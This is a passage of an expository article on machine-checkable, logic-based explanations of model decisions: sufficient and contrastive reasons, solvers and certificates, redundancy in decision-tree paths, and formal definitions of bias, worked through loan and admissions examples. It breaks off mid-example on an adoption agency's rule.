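# Machine-checkable explanations as evidence that a model's decisions are safe and fair

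## What a machine-checkable explanation is and what it is meant to show

A machine-checkable explanation states why a model made a decision, precisely enough for a program to test whether the explanation is true of the model. A model is a program that turns information about a case into a decision, usually by rules it learned from data rather than rules a person wrote. Courts have used such models to assess risk, companies to screen job applicants, and banks to grant or refuse credit. Since the late 2010s, researchers in logic and automated reasoning have developed checkable explanations as an alternative to the more popular methods, which approximate a model's behaviour and offer no guarantee. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) traces the work to two research teams that began independently. One hope is that explanations that pass a rigorous test could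 also serve as evidence that the decisions themselves are safe and fair, but that further step needs an argument.

### Three explanations of one refusal

*Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of a client who applies for a loan, gets a "No" from the bank's classifier (a model that sorts cases into classes), and asks why. Suppose the classifier uses four features of each applicant: whether she has a steady income, whether she missed a payment in the past year, whether she has a guarantor, and her sex. One applicant's values for these features make up an instance, and the output, approve or refuse, is the decision. Suppose also that the model approves an applicant if she has a steady income and either has missed no payment or has a guarantor. A trained model would not normally come with such a simple description, but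 this one lets the reader check everything by hand. Ana has a steady income, a missed payment and no guarantor, so the model refuses her.

The bank might send Ana a sentence: "We could not approve your application because of your recent credit history." This is easy to read and may well be true, but a program can't test it until someone specifies whether "because of" means that the missed payment was enough by itself or only that it contributed. How the sentence was produced also matters. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) considers systems in which a separate text generator learns to explain decisions by imitating human-written explanations. Such training favours text that sounds convincing and doesn't guarantee that the text matches what the model did.

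Or the bank might send a list of features with weights. Two methods for producing these lists dominate the field. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which treats the model as a black box. LIME makes many altered copies of the instance by switching off some of its features at random, runs the model on each copy, and gives each result a weight π that shrinks with the copy's distance from the original. It then fits a simple linear formula g to the model f by minimising the sum of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² over all copies z, with a cap on how many features g may use. The coefficients of g are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues require g to match the model only near the instance, because an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it fully describes the model. *Why Should You Trust My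 Explanation?* (2019) points out that the coefficients are also somewhat random because the copies are.

The other method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and uses a formula that game theorists devised for dividing a joint payoff among players. Start from the model's average output when one knows nothing about the applicant, reveal her features one at a time, and record how far each revelation moves the expected output. The size of each step depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders. In symbols, with M features and with v(S) for the expected output once one knows the features in the set S, feature i gets the weight

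φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave i out.

For Ana's case, approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, and we assume that all sixteen combinations of values are equally common. The model approves six of them, so the expected output starts at 0.375. It rises to 0.75 when we learn that Ana has a steady income, then falls to 0.5 when we learn of the missed payment and to 0 when we learn that she has no guarantor. Averaging each feature's effect over all orders gives about +0.21 for steady income, −0.29 each for the missed payment and the absent guarantor, and 0 for sex. These averages and the starting value add up to the model's output, 0. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up feature weights in this way, only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions, one of which is that the total matches the model's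 output. Exact computation is hard with many features because each extra feature doubles the number of sets S, so practical versions may assume that the features vary independently or that the model is linear.

The weights give Ana a fair idea of what counted against her. But she cannot tell from them that a guarantor alone would have changed the outcome, or whether someone else with a missed payment and no guarantor might have got the loan.

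A rule does settle the second of these. The bank could write that the model refuses any applicant with a missed payment and no guarantor, whatever her income and sex. Those two values together are a sufficient reason, which is roughly a smallest set of feature values that fixes the decision. The rule covers four of the sixteen possible applicants and is true only if the model refuses all four. A shorter rule, that a missed payment alone leads to refusal, is false because the model approves an applicant with a steady income, a missed payment and a guarantor. Marques-Silva raises the same objection to popular explanation methods, whose output can be consistent with both a declined loan application and an approved one.

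### Solvers, certificates, checkers and specifications

Anyone can try sixteen applicants one after another. With thirty yes-or-no features there would be more than a billion, and testing a rule calls for a solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of values satisfies a set of logical or numerical constraints. To test Ana's rule, one writes the model as a formula,

approve ↔ income ∧ (¬missed ∨ guarantor),

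and adds the constraints "missed", "¬guarantor" and "approve". The first two make the bracket false, so "approve" cannot be true, and the solver reports that no solution exists. The rule holds. For the shorter rule the added constraints are just "missed" and "approve", and the solver returns the applicant with a guarantor as a counterexample.

Solvers differ in the constraints they accept. SAT solvers handle statements built from true-or-false variables, SMT solvers add arithmetic and other theories, and mixed integer linear programming solvers work with linear inequalities over whole and real numbers. In the worst case, their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, but Marques-Silva reports that modern SAT solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables.

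Researchers have also used solvers to check explanations produced by other methods. Anchor is the easiest to check because it reports a short rule meant to hold whatever the other feature values are. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) describes a test that fixes the features Anchor reports and searches for an instance that has them but gets a different decision. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) applied a solver this way across five datasets and refuted 3.0% of Anchor's explanations on a lending dataset but 99.4% on a recidivism dataset. For LIME, the figures were 24.0% and 94.1%. The test is strict, since Anchor's designers aimed for rules that hold with high probability, and *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) found that some of the counterexamples combine feature values that background knowledge rules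 out. Still, the refutation rates differ greatly between datasets, and nobody could have seen this by reading the explanations.

When a solver produces a counterexample, the user can run it through the model and see for herself. When the solver reports that there is none, she has only its word, unless it also delivers a certificate: data that let someone else confirm a result without trusting whoever produced it. The program that accepts or rejects the certificate is the checker, and ideally it is small and simple. (Certification in the regulator's sense is another matter. There, as Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, explain, a third party gives written assurance that a product meets its requirements.)

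The idea is much older than machine learning. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) identify al-Khwarizmi's method for checking a multiplication as a partial forerunner. Their first example is the problem of deciding whether every point in a network can be coloured red or green so that each link joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program answers only yes or no. A certifying algorithm also supplies a certificate. If the answer is yes, the certificate is the colouring; if no, it is a closed loop with an odd number of links, around which two colours cannot alternate. Either certificate is easy to check, and the user need not know how the program found it, or even that an uncolourable network always contains an odd loop. But McConnell and colleagues insist that she must understand why the certificate proves the answer, however simple the checker is.

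*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) applies the same division of labour to safely running programs from untrusted sources. The consumer, who will run the code, publishes a safety policy that defines exactly what foreign code may do. The producer writes the code and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy. The consumer's machine checks the proof once and can then run the code any number of times without further checks. If somebody tampers with the package in transit, the proof will usually fail; if it still passes, the altered code also obeys the policy. The producer does the hard work of finding the proof, and the consumer has to trust only the policy and the checker. These can be small. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) reports a system with fewer than 2,700 lines of trusted code.

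Necula's safety policy is an example of a specification, the exact statement of the property to be proved. For a machine-learned model, the specification must also include assumptions about the data the model will meet, including data that nobody has yet seen. *Trustworthy AI* therefore expands the traditional problem, M ⊨ P (the model M has the property P), to D, M ⊨ P, where D states those assumptions. A proof applies only where D holds. It also covers only properties that have been stated exactly, and *Trustworthy AI* acknowledges that some, such as transparency, may be hard to state this way.

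### True of the model, correct, acceptable

An explanation is faithful if it is true of the model's actual behaviour. It can easily be plausible without being faithful, since *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as the power to convince, whether or not the model was right or the explanation faithful. Researchers on language models often ask for more than truth about behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines faithfulness as accuracy about the model's underlying reasoning process. It adds that researchers cannot observe this process directly, so they use proxies, whose results can vary across tasks and models. Ana's rule avoids that difficulty because it describes only inputs and outputs, and would be true of any model with the same behaviour, whatever its internal process. Some logic-based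 work depends on this. In *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, Darwiche (2020) describes how to compile certain classifiers into logic circuits with the same input-output behaviour, so that anything proved about the circuit's decisions also holds for the classifier's.

An explanation can be faithful even if the decision it explains is wrong. On one natural reading, a refusal is correct if the applicant would have failed to repay. Ana might have repaid in full, and the missed payment might have been a clerk's mistake, but her rule would still be true of the model. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the same distinction and warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a sound argument for the right answer.

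A correct decision can also be unacceptable, meaning that it fails the standards of safety or fairness that apply to it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it scored 94% on examples held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them from the atheism class. Most of the classifier's decisions were correct, but they were based on patterns that would be useless outside this dataset. As an example for fairness, if the bank's model were changed to refuse every woman without a guarantor, the rule "woman, no guarantor: refused" would pass the solver's test just as Ana's rule did. It would pass even if every one of those women would have defaulted.

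Tambon and colleagues describe a similar distinction in a proposal by the US Federal Aviation Administration, which would require three properties: that the defined behaviour is the desired one, that the system carries it out, and that nothing else in the system has an unacceptable effect on safety. The third is called "acceptability", but it is narrower than the notion at issue for Ana, which also includes fairness.

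### The argument from a passing check to an acceptable decision

Someone who offers a machine-checkable explanation as evidence that a decision is safe and fair needs premises to connect the two. Set out in full, the argument is this:

1. The explanation is faithful.
2. The explanation contains enough to decide whether the safety or fairness property holds.
3. The checker accepts only valid certificates, and the specification states the property that people actually care about.
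4. The model that passed the check is the model in use.
5. The people who have to rely on the explanation can read it.
6. The costs are bearable.

Therefore, machine-checkable explanations can establish, in practice, that a model's decisions are safe and fair.

If any of premises 1 to 4 is false, a passing check no longer supports the conclusion about the decision. Premises 5 and 6 are needed because the conclusion is about what explanations can do in practice. A proof that no one can follow, or that takes a year to compute, is still a proof, but it will not help Ana or the bank's auditor.

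Ana's rule leaves sex out, so the model would have refused a man with the same record. Premise 2 requires that such facts be enough to decide whether the model is fair, either to Ana alone or to all the bank's applicants. Premise 3 depends on whoever wrote the specification choosing the right property, because even a flawless checker will confirm a badly chosen one. Premise 4 would fail if the bank proved its results about one version of the model in January and retrained it in March. Premise 4 is also hard for an outsider to confirm when the bank keeps the model secret, so some researchers have turned to zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

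Many certificates are long formal objects that a layperson can't understand, so someone has to translate them into plain language, and the translation can be wrong. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) counts a translation as faithful only if the certificate can be reconstructed from the text alone, and its system passed an automated form of that test 90.0% of the time. A bank may also have to give up some accuracy to get a model that a solver can handle, and solving takes time. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that finding the best explanations of this kind for a neural network requires calling a verifier repeatedly, on problems whose running time often grows exponentially.

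## Sufficient reasons: explaining one decision in logic

A sufficient reason, like the rule the bank gave Ana, is faithful by definition, so it meets premise 1. But one decision can have many sufficient reasons, and a person given only one may be misled about what mattered, even though that reason is true.

### The definitions

Let κ be the model, a function that assigns a decision to every instance. Let v be the instance to explain, with vᵢ as its value for feature i, and let c = κ(v) be its decision. A set X of features fixes the decision if

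for every instance x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c.

A set of features X is a sufficient reason if it fixes the decision and no proper subset of X does. X is "smallest" in the sense that every feature in it is needed, but another sufficient reason for the same decision may have fewer features. Finding one with the fewest possible is a harder problem, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, report that experiments have not shown that doing so makes explanations much shorter. However, in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, it shortened the average explanation on a German credit dataset from 9.0 features to 6.3, though by less than one feature on the other four datasets.

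A contrastive explanation answers the question "why not?". A set Y of features can change the decision if

there is an instance x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

Y is a contrastive explanation if it can change the decision and no proper subset of Y can. A solver checks both definitions with the same kind of query, which holds some values in place and tests whether the decision can differ. X fixes the decision if the decision cannot differ when X is held in place, and Y can change the decision if the decision can differ when everything except Y is held in place.

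### Why the college admitted Greg

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, use a college's admissions rule with four yes-or-no features: whether the applicant passed the entrance exam (E), is applying for the first time (F), has high grades (G) and has work experience (W). The rule is

admit ↔ E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W).

To be admitted, an applicant must pass the exam and have at least one of a previous application, high grades or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before, lacks high grades and has work experience, so his instance is (E, ¬F, ¬G, W). He meets the rule for admission.

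Every sufficient reason for Greg's admission must contain E, because the rule rejects anyone who fails the exam. E alone isn't enough, because the rule also rejects a first-time applicant who passes but has neither high grades nor experience. A sufficient reason must also make the bracket true. Greg meets two of the conditions in the bracket, and either one makes it true, so his sufficient reasons are {E, ¬F} and {E, W}. The set {E, G} would also guarantee admission, but it can't be a reason for admitting Greg because he doesn't have high grades.

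Darwiche and Hirth define the complete reason for a decision as the disjunction of all its sufficient reasons. For Greg this is (E ∧ ¬F) ∨ (E ∧ W), which simplifies to E ∧ (¬F ∨ W). Another applicant, Susan, passed the exam, is applying for the first time, has high grades and has never worked. The rule admits her too, but her only sufficient reason is {E, G}, so the college admitted them for different reasons. Darwiche and Hirth reserve the word "because" for decisions with a single sufficient reason, so they can say that the college admitted Susan because she passed and has high grades. Greg has two sufficient reasons, so they can't give a similar explanation for him, but one can say that he would have been admitted even without work experience, because he passed and had applied before.

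If the college sends Greg only {E, W}, he gets a faithful explanation but could easily conclude that his job got him in, when he would have got in without it. The complete reason would prevent this mistake. Darwiche and Hirth prove that two instances that share a sufficient reason must receive the same decision, so the same sufficient reason can't explain both an approval and a refusal.

### How the two kinds of explanation determine each other

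Greg's contrastive explanations are {E} and {F, W}. Failing the exam would have been enough to get him rejected. If he passes, he would still be admitted as a first-time applicant because he has experience, and he would still be admitted without experience because he has applied before. The bracket becomes false only if both facts change, and he would then be rejected. G appears in neither explanation because gaining high grades couldn't hurt him.

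Ignoring feature values, Greg's sufficient reasons are {E, F} and {E, W}, and his contrastive explanations are {E} and {F, W}. A set hits a family of sets if it shares at least one member with each of them, and it is a minimal hitting set if none of its proper subsets does so. The minimal hitting sets of {E} and {F, W} are {E, F} and {E, W}, which are the two sufficient reasons. The minimal hitting sets of {E, F} and {E, W} are {E} and {F, W}, which are the two contrastive explanations.

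The same holds for every model and every instance. If a set X misses some contrastive explanation Y, then changing the features in Y can change the decision while X stays as it is, so X doesn't fix the decision. Conversely, if X doesn't fix the decision, then some instance agrees with v on X and gets a different decision. The features on which it differs from v all lie outside X and include a contrastive explanation, which X misses. The sets that fix the decision are therefore exactly those that hit every contrastive explanation, and the minimal ones are the sufficient reasons. A similar argument shows that the contrastive explanations are the minimal sets that hit every sufficient reason. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev trace the result to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems, and programs use it to list all the explanations of a decision.

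*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) shows that the complete reason contains both dual families, the contrastive explanations and the sufficient reasons. Greg's complete reason is E ∧ (¬F ∨ W). Its two factors, E and (¬F ∨ W), are his contrastive explanations, because getting a refusal requires making one of them false. Multiplying the formula out gives two terms, E ∧ ¬F and E ∧ W, which are his sufficient reasons.

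### The deletion algorithm

For a rule with four features one can find the reasons by inspection. For a trained model, a program usually starts with all the feature values of the instance, which trivially fix the decision, and tries to drop them one at a time. After each attempt it asks the solver whether the decision can now change. If it can, the program restores the feature; otherwise the feature stays out. With the order E, F, G, W, the run for Greg looks like this:

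| Feature to drop | Values still in place | Can the rule refuse? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | ¬F, ¬G, W | Yes, if he fails the exam | Restore E |
| F | E, ¬G, W | No, W makes the bracket true | Leave F out |
| G | E, W | No, for the same reason | Leave G out |
| W | E | Yes, with F, ¬G and ¬W | Restore W |

The program returns {E, W}. It never has to recheck a feature it has restored. E was necessary when three other values were fixed, and it stays necessary when fewer are fixed, because the solver then has more ways to reach a refusal.

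In the opposite order, the program drops W first. The values E, ¬F and ¬G remain, and the earlier application (¬F) keeps the bracket true, so W stays out. G stays out for the same reason. Dropping F as well would leave only E and make a refusal possible, so the program restores F. It restores E as before and returns {E, ¬F}. The explanation omits whichever of F and W the program tries to drop first.

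There is no logical reason to try removing features in one order rather than another, so whoever writes the program chooses the order. An institution that would rather not mention a certain feature can have the program try removing it first. The feature will then appear in the explanation only if every sufficient reason contains it. A single sufficient reason is therefore weak evidence about what a model ignores, which matters when the omitted feature is sex or race.

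The same procedure finds contrastive explanations if the program starts with every feature free to change, then tries fixing each one at its original value and keeps it fixed only if the decision can still change. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev trace the deletion algorithm to work on contradictory sets of constraints in the early 1990s, and they mention an argument that it was already implicit in John Stuart Mill's writing of 1843. The number of solver calls grows in proportion to the number of features, but each call can be slow.

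### How popular explanations fare against logical ones

With an exact definition, researchers could check how often popular methods come close to meeting it. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* introduces its test with a small model that sorts animals into seven classes. The model has one tree per class, which scores that class based on one yes-or-no question, and the class with the highest score wins. Anchor's explanation for why the model classified a pit viper as a reptile was that it had no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. All four are also true of a toad in the same dataset, which the model classifies as an amphibian.

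The deletion algorithm can repair such an explanation. The program starts with all of the viper's features and tries to remove Anchor's four last, so that they are the most likely to be kept. It returns the rule that an animal with no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail is a reptile. The reader can confirm this from the scores. With those six values fixed, every other class scores below −0.05, while "reptile" scores 0.0290 if the animal is venomous and −0.0445 if it isn't.

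The main experiment used boosted tree ensembles with 50 trees per class. Besides the lending and recidivism datasets, whose refutation rates differed widely, it covered three more datasets about people. The solver refuted 61.3% of LIME's explanations and 80.5% of Anchor's on census data about income, 71.9% and 84.4% on data about criminal defendants scored by the COMPAS system, and 85.3% and 99.7% on German credit data. Some explanations that were not refuted contained unnecessary features; on the COMPAS data, this was true of 20.6% of all LIME's explanations. On the German data, only one in a thousand of each method's explanations was a sufficient reason.

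These numbers did much to motivate the logical approach, but the test is even stricter for LIME than for Anchor, because LIME doesn't produce rules. The researchers gave LIME the number of features in a known sufficient reason, then treated the features it selected as if they were meant to fix the decision. A later test in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* added SHAP and accounted for feature constraints, which are facts about which combinations of values can occur. Most of the correctness rates were then above 80% for SHAP, 60% for Anchor and 40% for LIME. These rates are much higher than the 0.3% for Anchor on the German data, but the vast majority of the correct explanations still contained superfluous features. It seems fair to conclude that one can't rely on these methods without a check, and that the figures close to 100% don't show how often they fail on cases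 that could occur.

### Why a decision tree's own path is often too long

Using a model that people can read directly, such as a decision tree, does not entirely avoid these problems. The path from a tree's first question to its decision is always a faithful explanation, because anyone who gives the same answers gets the same decision. But Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) showed in *On Explaining Decision Trees* that the path often contains more than it needs to.

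Suppose the college writes its rule as a tree that checks the exam, then grades, then work experience and finally earlier applications, stopping as soon as the answer is settled. Greg is admitted on the path for applicants who passed the exam, don't have high grades and have work experience, so his mediocre grades appear among the grounds for admitting him. This happens even though none of the tree's checks can be removed. Reordering them would only pass the problem on to other applicants, because the rule offers alternative ways to get in and a tree has to check them one after another.

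A path in a decision tree can contain arbitrarily many more features than a sufficient reason for the same decision. Izza and colleagues consider a function of n yes-or-no features that is true if the first two are both true, or the next two, and so on through all the pairs. An instance that fails every pair except the last can have a path that mentions all n features, while its sufficient reason contains only two. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) proves that for some functions even the smallest possible tree has redundant paths, and also finds such paths in trees from textbooks and from software designed for interpretability.

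Izza and colleagues measured how common redundant paths are in trees learned from data. They trained trees on 80 public datasets with two tools, Interpretable AI and ITI. On average, 32.1% of paths were redundant in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% in the ITI trees. In some trees the share was above 85%. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev later summarised the problem as "often observed in more than 80% of the paths", which is too strong, because only three of the sixty trees with detailed results in the original paper exceed 80%.

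Redundancy is also easy to remove from a tree's explanations. A program can list the paths that lead to the opposite decision and note which of the applicant's values contradict each one. The college's tree has two paths to refusal. One is "failed the exam", which Greg's E contradicts. The other is "passed, no high grades, no experience, first application", which both W and ¬F contradict. A sufficient reason has to contradict both paths, so the sufficient reasons are again the minimal hitting sets, {E, W} and {E, ¬F}. A program that only trimmed Greg's path would never find {E, ¬F}, because that path ends before the question about earlier applications. In the experiments, removing the redundancy took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree with one tool and 0.29 seconds with the other.

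### Shorter reasons that hold with high probability

A reason can be long even when every feature in it is necessary. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) computed one sufficient reason for each of 3,755 predictions by tree ensembles and did the same for small neural networks. The reasons averaged 9.0 features for the ensembles and 19.7 for the networks. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) cite psychological studies which report that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, and can deal with only four or five that interact.

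Probabilistic reasons give up certainty in exchange for brevity. One sets a limit k on the number of features and then looks for a set S that minimises

P( κ(z) ≠ κ(v) | zᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S ), with |S| ≤ k,

where z is a random instance. This probability is the relevance error of S. Alternatively, one can fix the error one is willing to accept and look for the smallest S that stays within it. Koriche and colleagues illustrate the idea with an imaginary loan approval. A strict reason needs six conditions, while two of them, an income of at least 65,000 and a debt ratio of at most 30%, leave an error of 2%.

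For Greg, if k = 1, S = {E} and all combinations of the other features are equally common, one in eight applicants who pass the exam is refused, so the error is 12.5%. But if 80% of those who pass are applying for the first time, 70% lack high grades and 90% have never worked, and these features are independent, the error is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 50%, even though the rule and Greg's features are the same. A probabilistic reason therefore depends on the population as well as the model, and anyone who checks it has to know which population was used. It also brings back a milder form of the old problem, since an approved applicant and a refused one can now share a reason.

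Koriche and colleagues also extend the idea to models that output a number. Their explanation is a formula with at most k weights that must reproduce the model's output exactly for the instance being explained. In their example, a borrower is charged 8% interest, which the formula divides into −3 points for a low debt ratio and +11 for a short credit history. Because the relevance error is very hard to minimise directly, they instead minimise the average squared gap between the formula and the model on random instances, suitably scaled. They prove that the relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times this quantity, where σ measures how closely the random instances cluster around the one being explained. With two features and no clustering the factor is 4, and it approaches 1 as σ grows. In their experiments, both of their algorithms had lower relevance error than LIME across all the settings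 they varied. LIME's formulas also systematically failed to reproduce the model's output for the instance they were meant to explain.

### Rules over ranges of values

Numerical features cause a different difficulty. Suppose E comes from an exam mark, the pass mark is 50, and Greg scored 63. Under the definition, one of his sufficient reasons is "a mark of 63 and work experience". This is true, and no feature in it is superfluous, but it covers only applicants who scored 63.

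For decision trees, Darwiche and Ji solve this by dividing each numerical feature into intervals at the thresholds the tree uses. In one of their examples, a tree learned from flower measurements compares petal width with 0.6, 1.5 and 1.7. These thresholds divide the infinitely many possible widths into four intervals. All widths within an interval have the same effect on the tree's decision, so a reason can mention the interval instead of a number.

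Even an interval may be narrower than necessary. If the college's tree also compared marks with 80, to award scholarships, Greg's interval would run from 50 to just under 80, although an applicant with 90 gets in too. An algorithm can widen the interval by calling the solver repeatedly. Each time, it adds the neighbouring interval, checks whether the decision can now change, and keeps the wider range if it can't. The resulting reason still holds without exception, unlike a probabilistic one. It has as many conditions as before, but it covers more people and shows Greg where the pass mark is.

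### Counterfactuals with a guarantee

People who are turned down usually want to know what would have to change. Ana's contrastive explanations are {missed payment} and {guarantor}, so changing either feature can lead to approval. The definition guarantees only that some instance with a different decision exists, and doesn't specify what else about her situation must stay the same.

Ignatiev and colleagues add this information. Their counterfactual explanation has three parts: the features to change, an instance that shows their new values, and the support, which is a set of other features that must keep their old values. The new decision is then guaranteed whatever values the remaining features take. To compute such an explanation for Ana, a program first finds a contrastive explanation, say {guarantor}, and an instance that confirms it, in this case Ana with a guarantor and nothing else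 changed, whom the model approves. The program then runs the deletion algorithm on the approval, without trying to drop the guarantor, and gets {steady income, guarantor}, so steady income is the support. If Ana finds a guarantor and keeps her steady income, the model will approve her whatever her payment record and sex.

Skipping the guarantor is safe because the approval must depend on it. If it didn't, the model would also have approved Ana without a guarantor, but it refused her. Ignatiev and colleagues prove the general case, in which several features change at once.

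They compared this with a more ambitious kind of explanation, based on the work of the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. On their account, a claim about what would have happened under some condition is true if it holds in all the closest possible worlds where that condition is met. For a classifier, this means listing every instance that gets a different decision with as few changed features as possible. For the tree ensembles from 21 datasets, this exceeded the five-minute limit on 428 of the 3,755 predictions, and one of the completed lists had 17,697 entries. The three-part explanations were completed in every case, in an average of 2.1 seconds for the ensembles and 0.3 seconds for neural networks with two hidden layers of 16 and 8 units.

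Other programs return a single alternative instance with a different decision and no guarantee about any other instance. The new method provides a guarantee, usually without changing more features. It changed no more features than DiCE, a widely used program of this sort, in 87% of the cases for tree ensembles and 80% for networks. DiCE was faster on the ensembles. Ignatiev and colleagues warn against treating the comparison as a ranking, since the programs they tested don't all try to minimise the number of changes.

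The guarantee is much more useful for tree ensembles than for networks. With the ensembles, an average of 58.3% of the features could take any value, so a person could follow the advice while much else in her life changed. With the networks, only 17.4% could, and in 21.8% of cases none could, so the explanation covered a single instance. Choosing a better instance in the first step improved these figures to 22.2% and 11.8%. Even then, the features to change and the support together averaged 21 features, far more than the four or five that people can weigh against one another.

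## When the reasons for a decision show that it is unfair

Ana's rule shows whether her sex affected her own refusal, but not whether the model ignores sex for everyone. Darwiche and Hirth define bias precisely for both cases. A decision is biased if changing only protected features could change it, and a classifier is biased if it makes at least one biased decision. Whoever applies the definition chooses the protected features, and Darwiche and Hirth give gender, ethnicity and zip code as examples.

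### Biased decisions and biased classifiers

A decision is biased exactly when every one of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature. If some sufficient reason contains none, its features fix the decision, so changing the protected features can't affect the decision. Conversely, if the decision isn't biased, the unprotected values fix it by themselves, and the deletion algorithm, starting from those values alone, finds a sufficient reason with no protected feature.

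A program can run the deletion algorithm and try to drop the protected features first. If any of them has to stay, the decision is biased.

Darwiche and Hirth's second admissions rule adds one more way into the college, a rich hometown (R), which they treat as a protected feature:

admit ↔ E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W ∨ R).

Susan, the first-time applicant who passed the exam and has high grades but no work experience, is also from a rich town. Her sufficient reasons are now {E, G} and {E, R}. Since {E, G} contains no protected feature, her admission isn't biased, and she would have been admitted even if she were from a poor town.

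The other reason, {E, R}, proves that the classifier is biased. No feature can be dropped from a sufficient reason, so passing the exam isn't enough by itself, and the rule must refuse somebody who passed. That person can't come from a rich hometown, or {E, R} would have guaranteed her a place. If we change only her hometown, the rule admits her. In this case, the rule admits a first-time applicant from a rich hometown who passed the exam but has neither high grades nor work experience (E, F, ¬G, ¬W, R), and refuses an otherwise identical applicant from a poor hometown (E, F, ¬G, ¬W, ¬R). Both decisions are biased, the first in the applicant's favour and the second against her.

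The same argument shows that, in general, a classifier is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions has a sufficient reason that contains a protected feature. An unbiased decision can therefore reveal that the classifier is biased, although many don't. For example, when an applicant with high grades fails the exam, the only sufficient reason for her refusal is {E}, which doesn't show that hometowns matter.

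The distinction matters to people who want to complain. Suppose that Ana's bank also refused every woman without a guarantor. Her missed payment and lack of a guarantor would then be one sufficient reason for her refusal, and her sex and lack of a guarantor would be another. The bank would be discriminating against other women, but its refusal of Ana would still be unbiased, because it would also refuse a man with her record.

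When there are several protected features, a test for bias has to change them together. Another of Darwiche and Hirth's rules admits applicants with high grades if they passed the exam, are male or come from a rich hometown. Bob has high grades, failed the exam, and is a man from a rich hometown, so his sufficient reasons are {high grades, male} and {high grades, rich hometown}. Changing only his sex or only his hometown does not change the decision. But the rule refuses a woman from a poor hometown with the same grades and exam result, so Bob's admission is biased. *ReasonX* (2026) partly tests for such cases. For 1,000 instances, it searched for a way to change the decision by changing only age, sex or race, or two of these at once. It found that a decision tree depended substantially on these features. A boosted-tree model seemed to depend on them less, but the search examined only a simpler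 stand-in for that model.

A decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons, but the test doesn't require listing them. It is enough to replace every unprotected condition in the complete reason with "true" and check whether the result always holds. Susan's complete reason, E ∧ (G ∨ R), becomes true whatever R is, so her admission is unbiased. For the applicant admitted without high grades or experience, the complete reason is E ∧ R, which becomes R, so her admission is biased.

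### When some combinations of features cannot occur

So far, we have assumed that every combination of feature values is possible. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) shows that ignoring constraints between features can lead us to judge a fair decision unfair, or the reverse.

The way a program stores data can cause a false alarm about bias. Suppose it stores sex as two yes-or-no features, "male" and "female", and every employee in the data is one or the other. A model gives a bonus to employees who are male and met their goals, and to those who are female and met their goals, so everyone who met their goals gets one. A solver that lacks the constraint that every employee is male or female will produce an employee who met their goals but is neither and gets no bonus, which looks like bias.

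Constraints can also make bias impossible to demonstrate with a pair of people. Suppose that the law allows only women to take three months of parental leave, and that a company gives a bonus only to men. One of its employees took the leave and got no bonus. To prove this decision biased, one would need a man who took the same leave and got the bonus, but there can't be such a man. (The company's treatment of women who took no leave is easy to expose, because they do have male counterparts.)

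The usual definition of a sufficient reason doesn't help. If only possible people count, {female} fixes the decision, but so does {leave}, because everyone who took the leave is a woman. And {leave} contains no protected feature, so the decision would pass. Cooper and Bousdira exclude {leave} because {female} covers everyone it covers and other women besides. They count only what we can call the broadest reasons: sufficient reasons for which no other sufficient reason covers all the same possible people and more. The employee's only broadest reason is {female}, so they judge the decision unfair. (They reserve the name "PI-explanation" for broadest reasons, though elsewhere it is a synonym for "sufficient reason".)

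*Fairness Invariants* (2026) uses a definition in which the protected feature changes together with any features that logically depend on it. Under this definition, the employee's counterpart is a man who took no leave. He gets the bonus, so there is a pair after all, but someone has to decide which features should change along with sex.

Ignoring constraints can also make an unfair rule look fair. In Cooper and Bousdira's example, an adoption agency decides whether a couple is suitable for a child, using three features: whether the child is of the same race as the first parent (s₁), whether the child is of the same race as the second parent (s₂), and whether the parents are of the same race as each other (s). The example assumes that the agency may legitimately prefer parents of the child's race but may not discriminate against mixed-race couples, so only s is protected. The rule is

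suitable ↔ (s₁ ∧ s₂) ∨ (¬s₁ ∧ ¬s₂ ∧ s).

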